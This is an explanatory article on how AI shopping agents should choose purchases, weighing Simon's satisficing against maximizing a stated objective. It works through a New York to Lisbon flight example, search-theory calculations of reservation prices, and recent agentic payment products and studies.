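# Satisficing versus maximizing when AI agents shop on behalf of people

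## Handing a purchase to an AI agent

An AI shopping agent is a program that carries out some or all of a purchase for a person. The person describes what she wants in ordinary language. The agent searches shops or booking sites, compares what it finds, picks something, and buys it if it has permission and a means of payment. The trade press calls this agentic commerce. Google, OpenAI and Meta released such products in 2025 and 2026, and the card networks worked with them on ways for an agent to pay.

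When people ask an agent to buy something, they leave much of what they want unsaid. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight wants to pay little, but she would refuse some cheap flights. The agent can take the request literally and look for the lowest price, stop at the first flight she would find good enough, or work out her limits and look for the best flight within them. Each approach has defenders, who disagree partly over theory and partly over facts, such as how people shop and whether software can learn limits that nobody has told it.

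### From request to payment

*ШІ-агенти вирішуватимуть, що купувати* (2026), an overview from the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA, gives a typical request to a shopping agent: a work laptop for up to 35,000 hryvnias, with good battery life and a weight of up to 1.5 kg. The agent first turns the request into criteria it can check against product listings. It then collects offers from different shops, including delivery costs, warranties and return terms, and discards the laptops that don't meet the criteria. It chooses one laptop or a short list from the rest. Finally, it fills the cart, then pays once the buyer allows it.

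The stated objective is what the user literally asked the agent to maximize or minimize, such as the price in a request for "the cheapest". A hard constraint is a condition the user has stated that the purchase must meet. The laptop buyer has set two numerical ones, 35,000 hryvnias and 1.5 kg. Any option that meets every hard constraint is feasible, even if it isn't the best one.

A threshold is the lowest level of an attribute, or of overall value, that the user would accept. For attributes where less is better, such as price or travel time, it is the highest level she would accept. Economists call this a reservation level. The laptop buyer presumably has a threshold for battery life, since she would return a machine that died after an hour, but the agent cannot tell from the word "good" what that threshold is. A threshold that the user has but has not stated is a tolerance, and the agent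 has to infer it.

### Satisficing and maximizing

The American social scientist Herbert Simon set out the idea of settling for an acceptable option in a 1947 book on administration. In 1956 he named it satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". A satisficer searches until an option meets a threshold of acceptability, then takes it. Simon called this threshold the aspiration level, and a searcher who has found nothing acceptable after a while lowers it and keeps looking. A maximizer chooses the option that scores highest on an objective among all the options that can be found. Economic theory modelled people as maximizers, which Simon thought unrealistic because people often lack the information or computing power to find the best option.

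Let U(x) be the value of option x, and let U* be the highest value on offer. A maximizer picks an option with U(x) = U*. A satisficer with aspiration level A, where A is no higher than U*, accepts any option with U(x) ≥ A. A satisficer may end up with the best option, but only if it finds that option before any other acceptable one. A maximizer has to keep looking, which adds to its search cost, the time, money or effort needed to find and examine one more option. Under either definition, U could measure price alone or everything the buyer cares about, and much of the argument over shopping agents is about which of these the agent should use.

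### The flight to Lisbon

A traveller asks an agent for "the cheapest flight from New York to Lisbon on Friday, under $400". Her stated objective is a low price. Her hard constraints are the route, the day and the $400 ceiling. The booking site lists four flights, in this order:

| Flight | Price | Stops | Duration | Landing | Refundable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | $389 | none | 7 hours | daytime | yes |
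| B | $246 | one | 11 hours | daytime | not given |
| A | $212 | two | 19 hours | 02:10 | not given |
| C | $268 | none | 7 hours | daytime | no |

All four are feasible, but the traveller has left several things unsaid. Her tolerances are a trip of at most 12 hours, no landing between midnight and 6 a.m., and a price of at most $300, although she said $400. She would also pay up to $40 to avoid a stop, which sets an exchange rate between money and convenience but doesn't limit either. She does not care about refunds.

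Four ways of choosing lead to four different flights:

- Taking the lowest price gives A. This is exactly what the words of the request ask for. The traveller saves $34 over the next cheapest flight, spends 19 hours on the way and arrives in the middle of the night.
- Taking the first option under the stated ceiling gives D. The agent stops at the top of the list and spends $389, which is $89 more than she thinks reasonable. Part of what she gets for it is a right to a refund that she has no use for.
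- Taking the first option within all her tolerances gives B. Flight D fails on price, so the agent moves down one line. B passes on price, duration and landing time, and the agent never looks at C.
- Taking the best option within her tolerances gives C. Only B and C pass. C costs $22 more and has no stop, and since she would pay up to $40 to avoid one, she comes out as much as $18 ahead by her own reckoning.

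Flight A is a case of overshooting, because the agent improved the stated objective but made other attributes worse than the traveller would have accepted. Satisficing helps her only if the agent uses the right threshold. Flight D came from satisficing but is also a poor purchase, because the agent used the $400 in her request as its threshold when her real one was $300.

Small changes to the list also change the results. If it is sorted by price, A moves to the top, so an agent looking for the first flight under $400 also buys A. If C is listed above B, the agent that stops at the first flight within her tolerances buys C. If the price of C rises to $290, B becomes the best choice, because C would then cost $44 more than B and she would pay only $40 more for a nonstop flight.

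If the traveller had stated the 12 hours, the landing times and the $300 as hard constraints, an agent looking for the lowest price would have bought B. B is much better than A, but the agent would still have missed C, because a list of limits wouldn't include her willingness to pay $22 more for a nonstop flight.

### What agents could buy by late 2026

Google's agentic checkout and OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet both let an agent pay, and both wait for the buyer's approval first.

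As Srinivasan explained in *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* (2025), Google's announcement of its checkout feature, the buyer picks an item to track, down to the size and colour, and sets the amount she wants to spend. When the price falls within that budget, she gets a notification and, if the shop is eligible, an offer to have Google buy the item on the shop's own site. The first shops included Wayfair, Chewy and Quince. Before buying, Google asks her to confirm the purchase, the payment method and the shipping address. The agent then has very little discretion. According to Google's help page for the checkout, it buys only if the final price is no higher than the total she confirmed. If the price has gone up, the purchase fails and she pays nothing.

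This is satisficing with a stated threshold on a single attribute, price. It works because the buyer has already made the difficult choices herself and knows which coat she wants. Even on price, a shopper with a promo code might do better on her own, because the agent's checkout does not support promo codes or loyalty rewards.

In 2026 Google added products that take on more of the searching and choosing. Sood (2026), in *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*, described an agent that can use a person's signed-in accounts to do repetitive work on the web, such as narrowing down holiday flights, but needs the person's approval for sensitive actions. Universal Cart followed in October, and Ganapathy (2026), in *An intelligent new shopping cart*, presented it as a way to gather items from several retailers and track their prices. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*,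 reported that a month later Gemini users in the United States became able to pay by card through Visa and Mastercard.

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in the autumn of 2025 but soon moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), and by March 2026 it had turned to a redesigned way to find and compare products. It returned to payment on November 13, 2026, when OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a wallet for its personal agents, called dots, and promised a security check for every purchase. At launch, only adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States with eligible American cards could use the wallet.

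In *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, Constantin (2026) describes how a user hands a purchase to an agent. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. This creates a record of what she allowed the agent to buy. The payment network then issues a token, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details.

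A step like this is a strong guard against overreach, where the agent completes a purchase that the user would have wanted to confirm or refuse, whatever its quality. It is a weaker guard against a bad choice. If the agent has picked flight A, the traveller sees a ticket to Lisbon for $212, well under her ceiling, and may well approve it with her fingerprint without checking when the plane lands. She would not learn from the items, the total or the card that flight C exists.

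Both companies plan to let the agent buy without asking each time. Constantin reported that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, also described more control for the agents as the goal. Google has developed a standard for such purchases, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Google's Japanese-language post *Universal Cart などショッピングをサポートする新たな機能の紹介* explained how it should work. The user names the brands, products and budget, and the agent buys only when those conditions are met. A tamper-proof digital mandate records the user's authorization. Google said in the same post that it would bring AP2 to its products in the following months, starting with Gemini Spark.

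Limits of this sort are hard constraints. The Lisbon request would easily translate into one (this route, this Friday, no more than $400), and all four flights would pass. The mandate would stop the agent from buying a $450 ticket, but it would not keep the traveller off flight A or save her the $121 difference between C and D. AP2's records would not settle much afterwards either. They can show what information each party to a disputed transaction had, but as Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) pointed out, they don't help when the agent buys something the user did not approve.

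It is uncertain how many people want to buy this way. Mastercard forecasts that by 2030 more than one online shopper in ten will regularly use AI agents to buy things for them. InternetUA cautions that the figure rests on the company's own research and futurologists' estimates, and Mastercard has an interest in the market it is predicting. The forecast's regular users could include people who approve every order with a fingerprint, so it doesn't show how many shoppers would let an agent buy unsupervised.

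Sellers can also block shopping agents. Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026) reports that some retail sites accept agents while others, including Amazon, block them. Airlines have begun to block them too. Two days before OpenAI launched its wallet, United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) announced measures against unauthorized agents, both on the airline's own platforms and through travel agencies and aggregators. The airline warned of "unintended purchases", account changes and spent miles. It also raised the legal point that passengers checking in must acknowledge in person that their bags contain no banned substances. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) described the measures as an outright ban on bookings by agents. OpenAI has warned that some websites may also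 block agents unintentionally, and that fraud systems may decline or cancel legitimate orders.

Because of these blocks, an agent told to find the cheapest flight may not be able to book the cheapest one on sale. If the airline that sells flight C blocks agents, an agent that would have chosen C has to either settle for B or tell the traveller about C and leave her to book it herself.

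## The case for finding the best option on the stated objective

On this view, the agent should buy flight A, because the traveller asked for the cheapest flight and A is the cheapest on the list. Defenders can admit that she may regret the 19-hour trip. They hold that, over many purchases, she will do better with an agent that searches thoroughly for what she asked for than with one that stops early or acts on its own idea of what she meant.

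### The request as an optimization problem

Economists and operations researchers write decisions of this kind as constrained optimization. Qin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *COMPASS*, a test of AI agents on travel planning, used this form:

minimize f(x) over x in X, subject to gᵢ(x) = cᵢ and hⱼ(x) ≥ dⱼ

X is the set of all options, and x is one of them. The objective f gives each option a number, and smaller is better. If the goal is to maximize something, such as a hotel's rating, f is that quantity with a minus sign in front. The hard constraints require each attribute gᵢ to equal a set value cᵢ and each attribute hⱼ to be at least dⱼ. The solution, x*, is an option with the smallest f among those that meet these constraints.

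In the Lisbon request, X contains the four flights and f(x) is the price of flight x. The route and the day are equality constraints. The price ceiling is an inequality constraint, which we can write as −f(x) ≥ −400 by reversing the signs. All four flights meet the constraints and flight A is the cheapest, so x* is flight A and f(x*) is 212. The problem doesn't include stops, duration or landing time, so they cannot change the answer.

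### Her own words, and a result anyone can check

The request is the best evidence the agent has of what the traveller wants. She wrote it for this trip, and she knows things that the agent doesn't. She may be a student with more time than money, or she may have a friend in Lisbon who will pick her up from the airport at two in the morning. To pass over A, the agent would have to be confident that it understands her wishes better than her request expresses them.

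When users state no objective, the choice depends heavily on which AI model they use. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) told AI agents in a mock online shop to choose something that would suit a typical person. From the same eight fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit model 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. If they had been told to buy the cheapest watch, competent agents would all have bought the same one.

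A stated objective also makes the agent accountable, because other people can check the result. Qin and colleagues turned each hard constraint into a database filter, listed every travel plan that passed, and computed f for each, so they knew the best possible answer before marking an agent's work. They chose this method over an AI judge because a judge cannot tell an acceptable plan from the best one. For the Lisbon flights, the agent's error is f(x) − f(x*), which is $0 for A, $34 for B, $56 for C and $177 for D. A test of the hard constraints alone would not detect these differences. Qin and colleagues found that agents met such constraints far more often than they found the best plan.

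In an even simpler check, Allouah and colleagues showed agents listings that were identical except that one was cheaper. When the difference was small, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper item about 9% of the time. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it more than 63% of the time when the discount was 1%. We can call these choices mistakes without knowing anything about the buyer's tastes.

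Stockbrokers already have a duty of this kind. In the United States, *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning*, a rule from their regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), requires a broker to use reasonable diligence to get the customer a price "as favorable as possible under prevailing market conditions". One measure of diligence is the number of markets the broker checked. According to FINRA's *Customer Order Handling*, a firm that doesn't review its orders one by one must conduct "regular and rigorous" reviews of how well it carried them out. Regulators could require the same of companies that run shopping agents.

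The comparison works best for identical goods. A share is the same on every exchange, whereas flights A and C are very different trips. Qin and colleagues could score their agents exactly because they restricted the objectives to things a computer can calculate, such as a price, a rating or the number of wish-list features a plan includes. The traveller may care most about something harder to calculate.

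### Who keeps the difference

When an agent settles early, the seller may keep money that the buyer could have saved. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which AI assistants ordered from restaurants and contractors, which also had AI agents. The researchers measured a customer's gain from a purchase as

U = V × F − P

where V is what it is worth to her to have her need met, F is 1 if the purchase includes everything she required and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the price. Among offers that qualify, V × F is always the same, so every extra dollar in P moves from the customer to the business.

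The researchers told the assistants to find the lowest qualifying price, but 60 to 100% of the time the assistants accepted the first proposal they received, and they almost never took the third. A restaurant selling to these assistants gains more by answering quickly than by lowering its prices or improving its food.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a single illustrative negotiation from the seller's side. An untrained selling agent settled too soon, accepting $19.00 for an item, 25 cents above cost. It captured 1.5% of the available gain and left the rest to the buyers. After training, the agent held to the list price of $34.99 until one buyer offered $32.50, and it captured 84.7% of the gain.

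Sellers can take back part of what a determined agent saves. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated thirty car-rental markets in which half the customers received an assistant. When sellers could not change their prices, assistants with permission to act cut their users' spending by $13.70 per day. When sellers could adapt, they raised their daily rates and the saving fell to $8.70. Of that, $3.70 came from securing cars for customers who would otherwise have had to take taxis. The assistants also saved money by cancelling an unwanted add-on rather than finding a lower rate, so the study is only a rough guide to how much of the savings from searching for the lowest price would last.

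### Software does not get tired

Comparing offers is work, which gives people a good reason to settle early. Montgomery, Hosanagar and colleagues (2001), in *Designing a Better Shopbot*, described a search for a Tom Clancy novel on Dealtime, a price-comparison site. After 30 seconds it returned 57 offers, from $16.45 to $40.22. For illustration, they valued the effort of one comparison at about ten cents and assumed that comparing P offers with A attributes each requires (P − 1) × (A − 1) comparisons. With four attributes, the 57 offers would take 168 comparisons, or about $17 worth of effort, which is more than the price of the cheapest copy.

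A program can sort 57 offers by price almost instantly, so it doesn't need to copy the human shortcut of settling for a good-enough offer. Its thoroughness might also help other shoppers. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that easier search can make sellers compete harder.

Searching still uses computing resources. *Subsidizing Sequential Search* (2026) treats each product an agent inspects as a series of computing steps with a measurable cost. Agents don't tire, but they can lose track of what they have found, and they can do worse when they have more to look through. In *Magentic Marketplace*, customers' gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 when their assistants started with a hundred search results instead of three. The researchers suspected that the models' limitations and the design of the market both contributed. Those models date from 2024 and 2025,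 and an agent that put the offers in a table and sorted it would avoid much of the trouble.

### From Kasbah to a better shopbot

In *Kasbah*, Chavez and Maes described a marketplace they built at the MIT Media Lab in 1996, where software agents bought and sold things for their owners. A buyer told her agent the price she wanted to pay, the most she would pay, and the date by which she needed the item. The agent started bidding at the desired price and moved towards the maximum as the date approached. In one demonstration, an agent that started at 70 and could go up to 110 bought an ace of spades for 79.

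The agent used its current bid as a threshold and bought from the first seller who met it. Users were disappointed when their agents accepted an offer while a better one was available. Chavez and Maes agreed that this was a mistake no human shopper would make.

*A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, describes a one-day trial of a revised design in October 1996 with about 200 people. Before making an offer, an agent now asked the marketplace which trader had the best current price and went to that trader. Buyers also chose how quickly their agents would raise their bids. "Anxious" agents paid about 45 units of play money for a mug on average, and "frugal" ones paid about 25, but 90% of the anxious agents got a mug and only 65% of the frugal ones did. The owners picked the strategies themselves and often changed their prices during the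 day, so we can't attribute the whole difference to patience.

The trial also gave some support for taking requests literally. Early tests suggested people were uneasy about leaving a purchase to an agent whose behaviour was complex and hard to predict, so the team made the agents simpler.

Buying at a price threshold has since returned in Google's checkout and in Amazon's Auto-Buy, which can buy a product automatically once it reaches a target price, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026).

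Kasbah's agents weighed only price. Montgomery and colleagues wanted a shopbot, a program that searches many online shops, to weigh everything that mattered to the buyer. Leaving out the terms for waiting, effort and chance, their bot scored each offer as

u(x) = β₁a₁(x) + β₂a₂(x) + … + βₖaₖ(x)

where aⱼ(x) is the value of attribute j for offer x, and the weight βⱼ is how much the buyer cares about that attribute. Maximizing u is the same as minimizing −u, so this is the earlier optimization problem with a fuller objective.

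Their example uses weights from a study of what Dealtime's users bought in 1999. One day's faster delivery was worth about $0.10 to these shoppers, and Amazon's name was worth $2.46. A dollar of shipping deterred them almost twice as much as a dollar on the book's price. With these weights, the bot's best offer came from a shop that charged $15.19 and shipped for free, even though Buy.com had the lowest total, $10.39 plus $3.95 for shipping.

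The new design could make trade-offs because a weighted score lets fast delivery make up for a higher price, whereas thresholds test each attribute separately. Montgomery and colleagues cited an earlier experiment by Widing and Talarzyk, in which ranking products by a weighted average worked better than letting users set cutoffs.

To do this, the bot had to know each buyer's weights, and Montgomery and colleagues assumed that it did. They suggested that it could learn them from past purchases or ask questions before searching, but the same person might want one book quickly and another cheaply. Weights taken from past purchases also include people's quirks, such as minding a dollar of shipping more than a dollar on the price of the book. Both add the same amount to the bill, so it isn't obvious that a bot helps anyone by spending 85 cents more to avoid a shipping charge.

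Montgomery and colleagues had the bot show the buyer a short list and let her choose, because even with the right weights it could not fully predict what she would like. When an agent buys on its own, she loses the chance to correct its choice before the purchase.

### When "cheapest" is shorthand

The main objection to buying flight A is that people often say "cheapest" when they care about other things too. The traveller probably meant the cheapest flight she would be willing to take, and a human travel agent would have understood that. Her words are good evidence of what she wants, but they leave most of it out. A more thorough search can even make the result worse, since the cheapest flight in a longer list may be cheap because it is so unpleasant.

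Defenders of maximizing reply that the cure is a fuller objective, and that a weaker search would cure nothing. Stopping early leads to A as well when the list is sorted by price. Suppose instead that the agent knows the traveller would pay $40 to avoid each stop. The objective becomes f(x) = price + 40 × stops:

| Flight | Price | Added for stops | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $212 | $80 | $292 |
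| B | $246 | $40 | $286 |
| C | $268 | $0 | $268 |
| D | $389 | $0 | $389 |

The agent now buys C, the best flight for her, although it still has no information about her limits on duration and landing time. The same fix works for hidden fees. Sellers in Huang and Xiao's simulation advertised cars at about $70 a day, which was below their cost of $80, and made up the difference with extra charges. An agent that minimizes the total bill would not choose a car just because its daily rate is low.

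The reply is right about the search, but it requires a lot of the user. If flight C sells out, B beats A by only $6, so a $10 discount on A would put the traveller back on the 19-hour trip. To prevent that, she also has to state her limits on duration and landing time. Her next trip may involve something she has never thought to mention, such as a change of airport between flights.

Many people could not write down such an objective. Chavez and Maes doubted that an ordinary person could describe their strategy for buying or selling, and many of their users wanted the agent to decide even the desired price. For the October trial, the team considered letting owners link several agents so that the others would stop when one bought something, but left the feature out because they thought it would take too long to teach.

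A shopper may also have no complete objective to write down. Montgomery and colleagues acknowledged that people may form their preferences while choosing. The traveller might not realise that she would pay $40 to avoid a stop until she sees B and C side by side.

The agent would then have to fill in the objective by asking her or studying her past choices. The arguments from price and tireless search would still favour looking hard for the best option. But the agent would no longer be relying on her words alone, so the check on its work would be weaker. An auditor could still calculate f(x) − f(x*), but if f is the agent's guess, a result of zero shows only that the agent found the best flight according to that guess.

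## The case for stopping at the first option that is good enough

An agent that stops at the first flight within the traveller's tolerances buys B and never looks at C. Simon's reason for choosing this way was that people usually cannot find the best option. Economists gave another reason, which is that even when a buyer could find the best option, looking further often costs more than it saves. Cheap computing weakens the economists' reason more than Simon's.

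### Simon's house seller

In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon proposed a way of choosing that takes less knowledge and calculation than finding the best option. His example was a man selling a house whose aspiration level, the price he thinks is acceptable, is $15,000. Any offer above that is satisfactory and any offer below it is not, so he needs only two values, 1 and 0, to judge an offer.

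Simon gave two replies to the objection that the seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. First, buyers may turn up one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each offer before he sees the next. He takes the first one that reaches his minimum, since the $25,000 buyer may never come. Second, extra money may matter less and less to the seller as the price rises, in which case a scale that rates each price only as acceptable or unacceptable can come close to describing what he wants.

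The standard for what is good enough changes with experience. A seller raises it when good offers are easy to find and lowers it when there are none, so the search eventually ends. Simon called this principle vague and did not specify how fast the standard should change. A chooser who finds nothing acceptable can also widen the search, and more persistent choosers rely more on doing so. An agent that found no acceptable flight on one site could accept a longer trip or try another site.

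Simon applied the same idea to choices with several attributes. Someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige may have no common unit for them, but she can still set a minimum for each and accept a job that meets every minimum. The traveller's limits on price, duration and landing time work this way. An agent that uses them doesn't need to know what an hour of her time is worth in dollars.

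In terms of the optimization problem that Qin and colleagues used, Simon's chooser stops trying to minimize f(x) and requires only that f(x) ≤ K, where K is an acceptable price. The objective becomes one more constraint, and any option that meets all the constraints will do. This can save a lot of work. Simon tried a similar shortcut on two chess positions, where looking eight moves ahead for each player would have meant considering about 10²⁴ sequences. By looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100.

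In his 1956 paper, Simon considered the chooser's surroundings. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in their review *Satisficing*, describe his example of an organism with very limited mental powers that survives by using a satisficing rule suited to its environment. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version, shows how much the organism's vision matters when food is rare. Shopping is similar. If most flights to Lisbon would suit the traveller, an agent will find one quickly in almost any order of search. If only one in fifty would, an agent that opens listings one at a time needs far more steps than an agent that can filter the whole list.

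### What people have to do and what software should do

Simon was mainly describing people. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), he wrote that they accept good-enough options "not because less is preferred to more but because there is no choice". *Economic Rationality*, a set of course notes, states more bluntly that no one will satisfice if they can just as well optimize. Taken alone, this claim about people gives a program that doesn't tire no reason to stop at a good-enough option.

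The claim that satisficing is a good way to choose needs its own support. Simon thought his definitions could guide choices as well as describe them, and that they might help people design and use computers. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he expected the advice to change as computers became more powerful. He also said that when a problem is too complicated to solve exactly, a decision maker can find the best solution to a simplified version or a satisfactory solution to a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general. Flight A is the best solution to a problem that leaves out stops, hours and landing times, while Flight B is a satisfactory solution to a problem that includes them.

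According to Artinger and colleagues, satisficing usually does worse than optimizing when the chooser knows all the options, the possible outcomes and their probabilities. But when some of these are unknowable, or there are too many combinations to check, a simple satisficing rule can beat a more elaborate method. An agent can fully compare four fares on a screen, but a trip with a choice of 50 outbound flights, 50 return flights, 200 hotels and 20 hire cars has ten million combinations, and some prices will change before the agent has checked them.

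The same review reports field evidence from online used-car dealers. Nearly all started with a high price, held it for a fixed period, then lowered it until the car sold, much as Simon's seller would. Dealers with more competitors nearby cut the price sooner. This suggests that experienced sellers adapt the rule to local conditions, but it doesn't show whether a different rule would earn them more.

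### What one more quote is worth

Economists arrived at thresholds by assuming a buyer who optimizes but must spend time or money to examine each option. George Stigler popularized the subject in 1961 with a paper that used the purchase of a second-hand car as its example. His buyer decides in advance how many sellers to ask. In 1970 John McCall analysed a job seeker who receives one offer at a time and decides after each whether to continue. The best policy is to set a reservation wage and accept the first offer that reaches it. This is satisficing, except that the threshold comes from a calculation. Simon had derived a similar rule in the appendix to his 1955 paper, but he had doubts about the approach and complained that Stigler had poured search theory back into "the old bottle of classical utility maximization".

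The calculation is short. Suppose a quote for a trip is equally likely to fall anywhere between $200 and $400, each new quote costs c dollars in time, money or effort, and the supply of quotes never runs out. The agent already has a quote of r. The next one is lower with probability (r − 200)/200, and when it is lower, it saves (r − 200)/2 on average. The expected saving from one more quote is therefore

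(r − 200)/200 × (r − 200)/2 = (r − 200)²/400

The agent should continue as long as this is more than c and stop when it is less. Setting the two equal gives the reservation price:

r = 200 + 20√c

Since each quote has a (r − 200)/200 chance of being low enough, the agent needs 200/(r − 200) quotes on average.

| Cost per quote | Stop at any price below | Expected number of quotes | Average price paid |
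|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $289 | 2.2 | $245 |
| $2 | $228 | 7.1 | $214 |
| $0.05 | $204 | 44.7 | $202 |

The average price paid plus the average cost of the search equals r, so a buyer offered that price is indifferent between buying now and starting again. Simon's house seller is likewise indifferent at his best acceptance price, because it equals what he can expect to get if he refuses today's offers.

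Being able to stop early saves money. If each quote costs $2, a buyer who fixes the number of quotes in advance does best with nine. On average, she pays $220 for the trip and $18 for the search, or $238 in all. A buyer who stops at the first price below $228 spends about $228 in all on average, because she doesn't keep paying for quotes after she gets a low one.

Martin Weitzman extended the rule in 1979 to options that differ from one another. Each option has its own reservation price, at which the expected saving from checking it equals the cost of checking. The buyer checks the option with the lowest reservation price first and stops once she has found a price below the reservation prices of all the unchecked options. Suppose a fare on one site is equally likely to be anywhere between $200 and $400 and costs $2 to check, while a fare on a second site is equally likely to be anywhere between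 $250 and $350 and costs 5 cents to check. Both average $300, but their reservation prices are $228 and $253. The buyer should start with the first site, even though it costs more to check, because a fare below $253 there would end the search. If she started with the second site, she would always want to check both, because even the lowest possible fare there, $250, is above the first site's reservation price.

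### When a quote costs five cents

A cost of $20 per quote might suit a person who spends half an hour on each one. Five cents is closer to what a program would need. If the agent applies the table to the Lisbon list and looks only at price, at $20 it refuses D and buys B for $246. At $2, it refuses D and B and buys A for $212. At 5 cents, it would stop early only for a flight below $204. There is none, so it reads the whole list and goes back to A, the cheapest.

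The economists' argument for settling therefore disappears as search gets easier. As c approaches zero, r approaches the lowest possible price, and the satisficer behaves like a maximizer and makes the same mistakes. An agent with a reservation price of $204 overshoots just as badly as one told to find the lowest price. If the agent could measure everything the traveller cares about instead of price alone, easy search would lead it to C, which a maximizer would also buy.

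Unlike the traveller's tolerance of $300, the reservation price changes with the cost of search, because it is the fare at which looking for a better deal stops being worthwhile. A fare of $280 is within her tolerance in every row of the table, but she should stop searching at that price only in the first.

Simon's argument about attributes without a common unit holds up better. An agent can read every fare on the internet and still not know how the traveller weighs eight hours against $34. Simon stressed that a chooser generally lacks such weights and also doesn't know how much effort it would take to find more options.

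### What could keep the threshold relaxed

The traveller's waiting time can also add to the cost of each quote. Suppose the agent opens one site at a time while she waits, and each extra quote causes a delay she values at 45 cents. Adding 5 cents for computing makes c 50 cents. The agent should now stop at the first quote below $214, which takes about 14 quotes instead of 45. But if it queries all the sites at once, she waits only for the slowest, and another quote adds little or nothing to the delay. If it works overnight, she may not mind the wait at all. A cost raises the reservation price only if it grows with each additional quote.

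Some checks also take much more computation than others. An agent can read a price from a data feed with very little computation, but checking the baggage rules, the cancellation terms and the reviews of a hotel may take many steps. Under Weitzman's rule, the agent would do the longer checks only for options that still have a chance of beating the best one found so far. It can then come close to maximizing on price while satisficing on details that take more work to verify.

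Vanishing fares can be a reason to settle early when few chances remain. They would change nothing in the calculation above, because the supply of quotes never runs out and the reservation price stays the same, so a buyer would never return to a price she had refused. Suppose instead that the agent will see four quotes at no cost, each equally likely to be anywhere between $200 and $400, and each disappears if refused. We can work backwards, as Simon did for the house. The last quote will average $300, so the agent should accept the third if it is below $300. An agent that reaches the third quote will therefore pay an average of $250 half the time and $300 the other half, or $275 overall, so it should accept the second quote if it is below $275. The same reasoning gives a threshold of about $261 for the first.

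An agent following this rule pays about $252 on average. If the fares stayed available, it could take the lowest of the four, which averages $240. Search is free here, but the agent still relaxes its threshold because it can't return to a fare it has passed up. It should relax the threshold much less when many more quotes remain. With forty still to come, it should accept only fares of about $209 or less.

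A buyer who cannot return to earlier offers and does not know what prices are normal faces a different problem, the secretary problem. Artinger and colleagues give the classic solution, which is to look at the first 37% of the options without choosing, then take the first one that is better than all of those. With 57 offers, the agent would pass over the first 21. This gives the best chance of getting the best option, but that chance is only about 37%. A buyer who wants a good price on average should start choosing sooner.

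Most shopping sites let an agent return to an earlier offer, at least for a few minutes. Some sellers also hold a price or allow free cancellation, so an agent can reserve an acceptable fare and keep looking. The case for settling early is strongest when few seats are available, prices change quickly and cancelling costs money.

### When the agent does not know the market

So far the agent has known the range of prices, but on an unfamiliar route it may not know whether a $220 fare is a bargain or normal. Ma (2026), in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, works out when a person reading a ranked page of results should stop if she doesn't know how good the page is. Inspecting each item takes effort, but it gives her another candidate and teaches her about the items she hasn't seen. Michael Rothschild studied search with this kind of learning in 1974, and Ma adds that an item's rank is also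 a clue to its quality.

Ma's rule is to stop after t items if

Mₜ − mₜ ≥ αₜ₊₁ + κₜ

where Mₜ is the value of the best option so far, mₜ is her current estimate of the page's average, αₜ₊₁ is how much better or worse than average she expects the next item to be because of its rank, and κₜ is a margin that depends on the cost of looking and on her uncertainty. The best find has to stand out from the rest of the page, so no fixed level of quality is enough by itself.

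The exact margin has no simple formula, but a buyer who looks only one step ahead can use

κₜ = s × g⁻¹(c/s)

Here s is the standard deviation of her forecast for the next item, and g(d) is the average amount by which a draw from a standard normal distribution exceeds d, counting draws below d as zero. This shortcut never makes her search longer than the exact rule would, and in Ma's simulations the two gave nearly identical results.

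For example, suppose the agent expects fares on a route to average $300. The standard deviation is $50 for that estimate and $50 for individual fares around the average. Each quote costs $2, and the list is in no useful order, so α is zero. Lower prices are better, so the agent checks how far its best price is below the estimated average.

| Quote | Price | Estimated average | Best price is below it by | Margin needed to stop |
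|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $220 | $260 | $40 | $89 |
| 2 | $340 | $287 | $67 | $82 |
| 3 | $360 | $305 | $85 | $79 |

The first quote could mean that the whole route is cheap, so the agent keeps looking. The next two quotes are expensive, which makes the $220 fare look low by comparison, and the agent goes back and buys it. If it had been told at the start that fares averaged $300, it would have needed a margin of only $68 and would have bought the first fare immediately. An agent new to a market therefore has good reason to check a few more prices than an expert would.

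A very bad result can end the search too. If the first hotel is awful, the others are probably poor as well, and the person may do better with an alternative she already has, such as staying with a friend. If it is only mediocre, she keeps looking. She may also trust the ranking so much that she stops after the top item regardless of its quality, and either takes it or falls back on her alternative. We therefore can't tell from a short search alone whether she was pleased, disappointed or never meant to look further.

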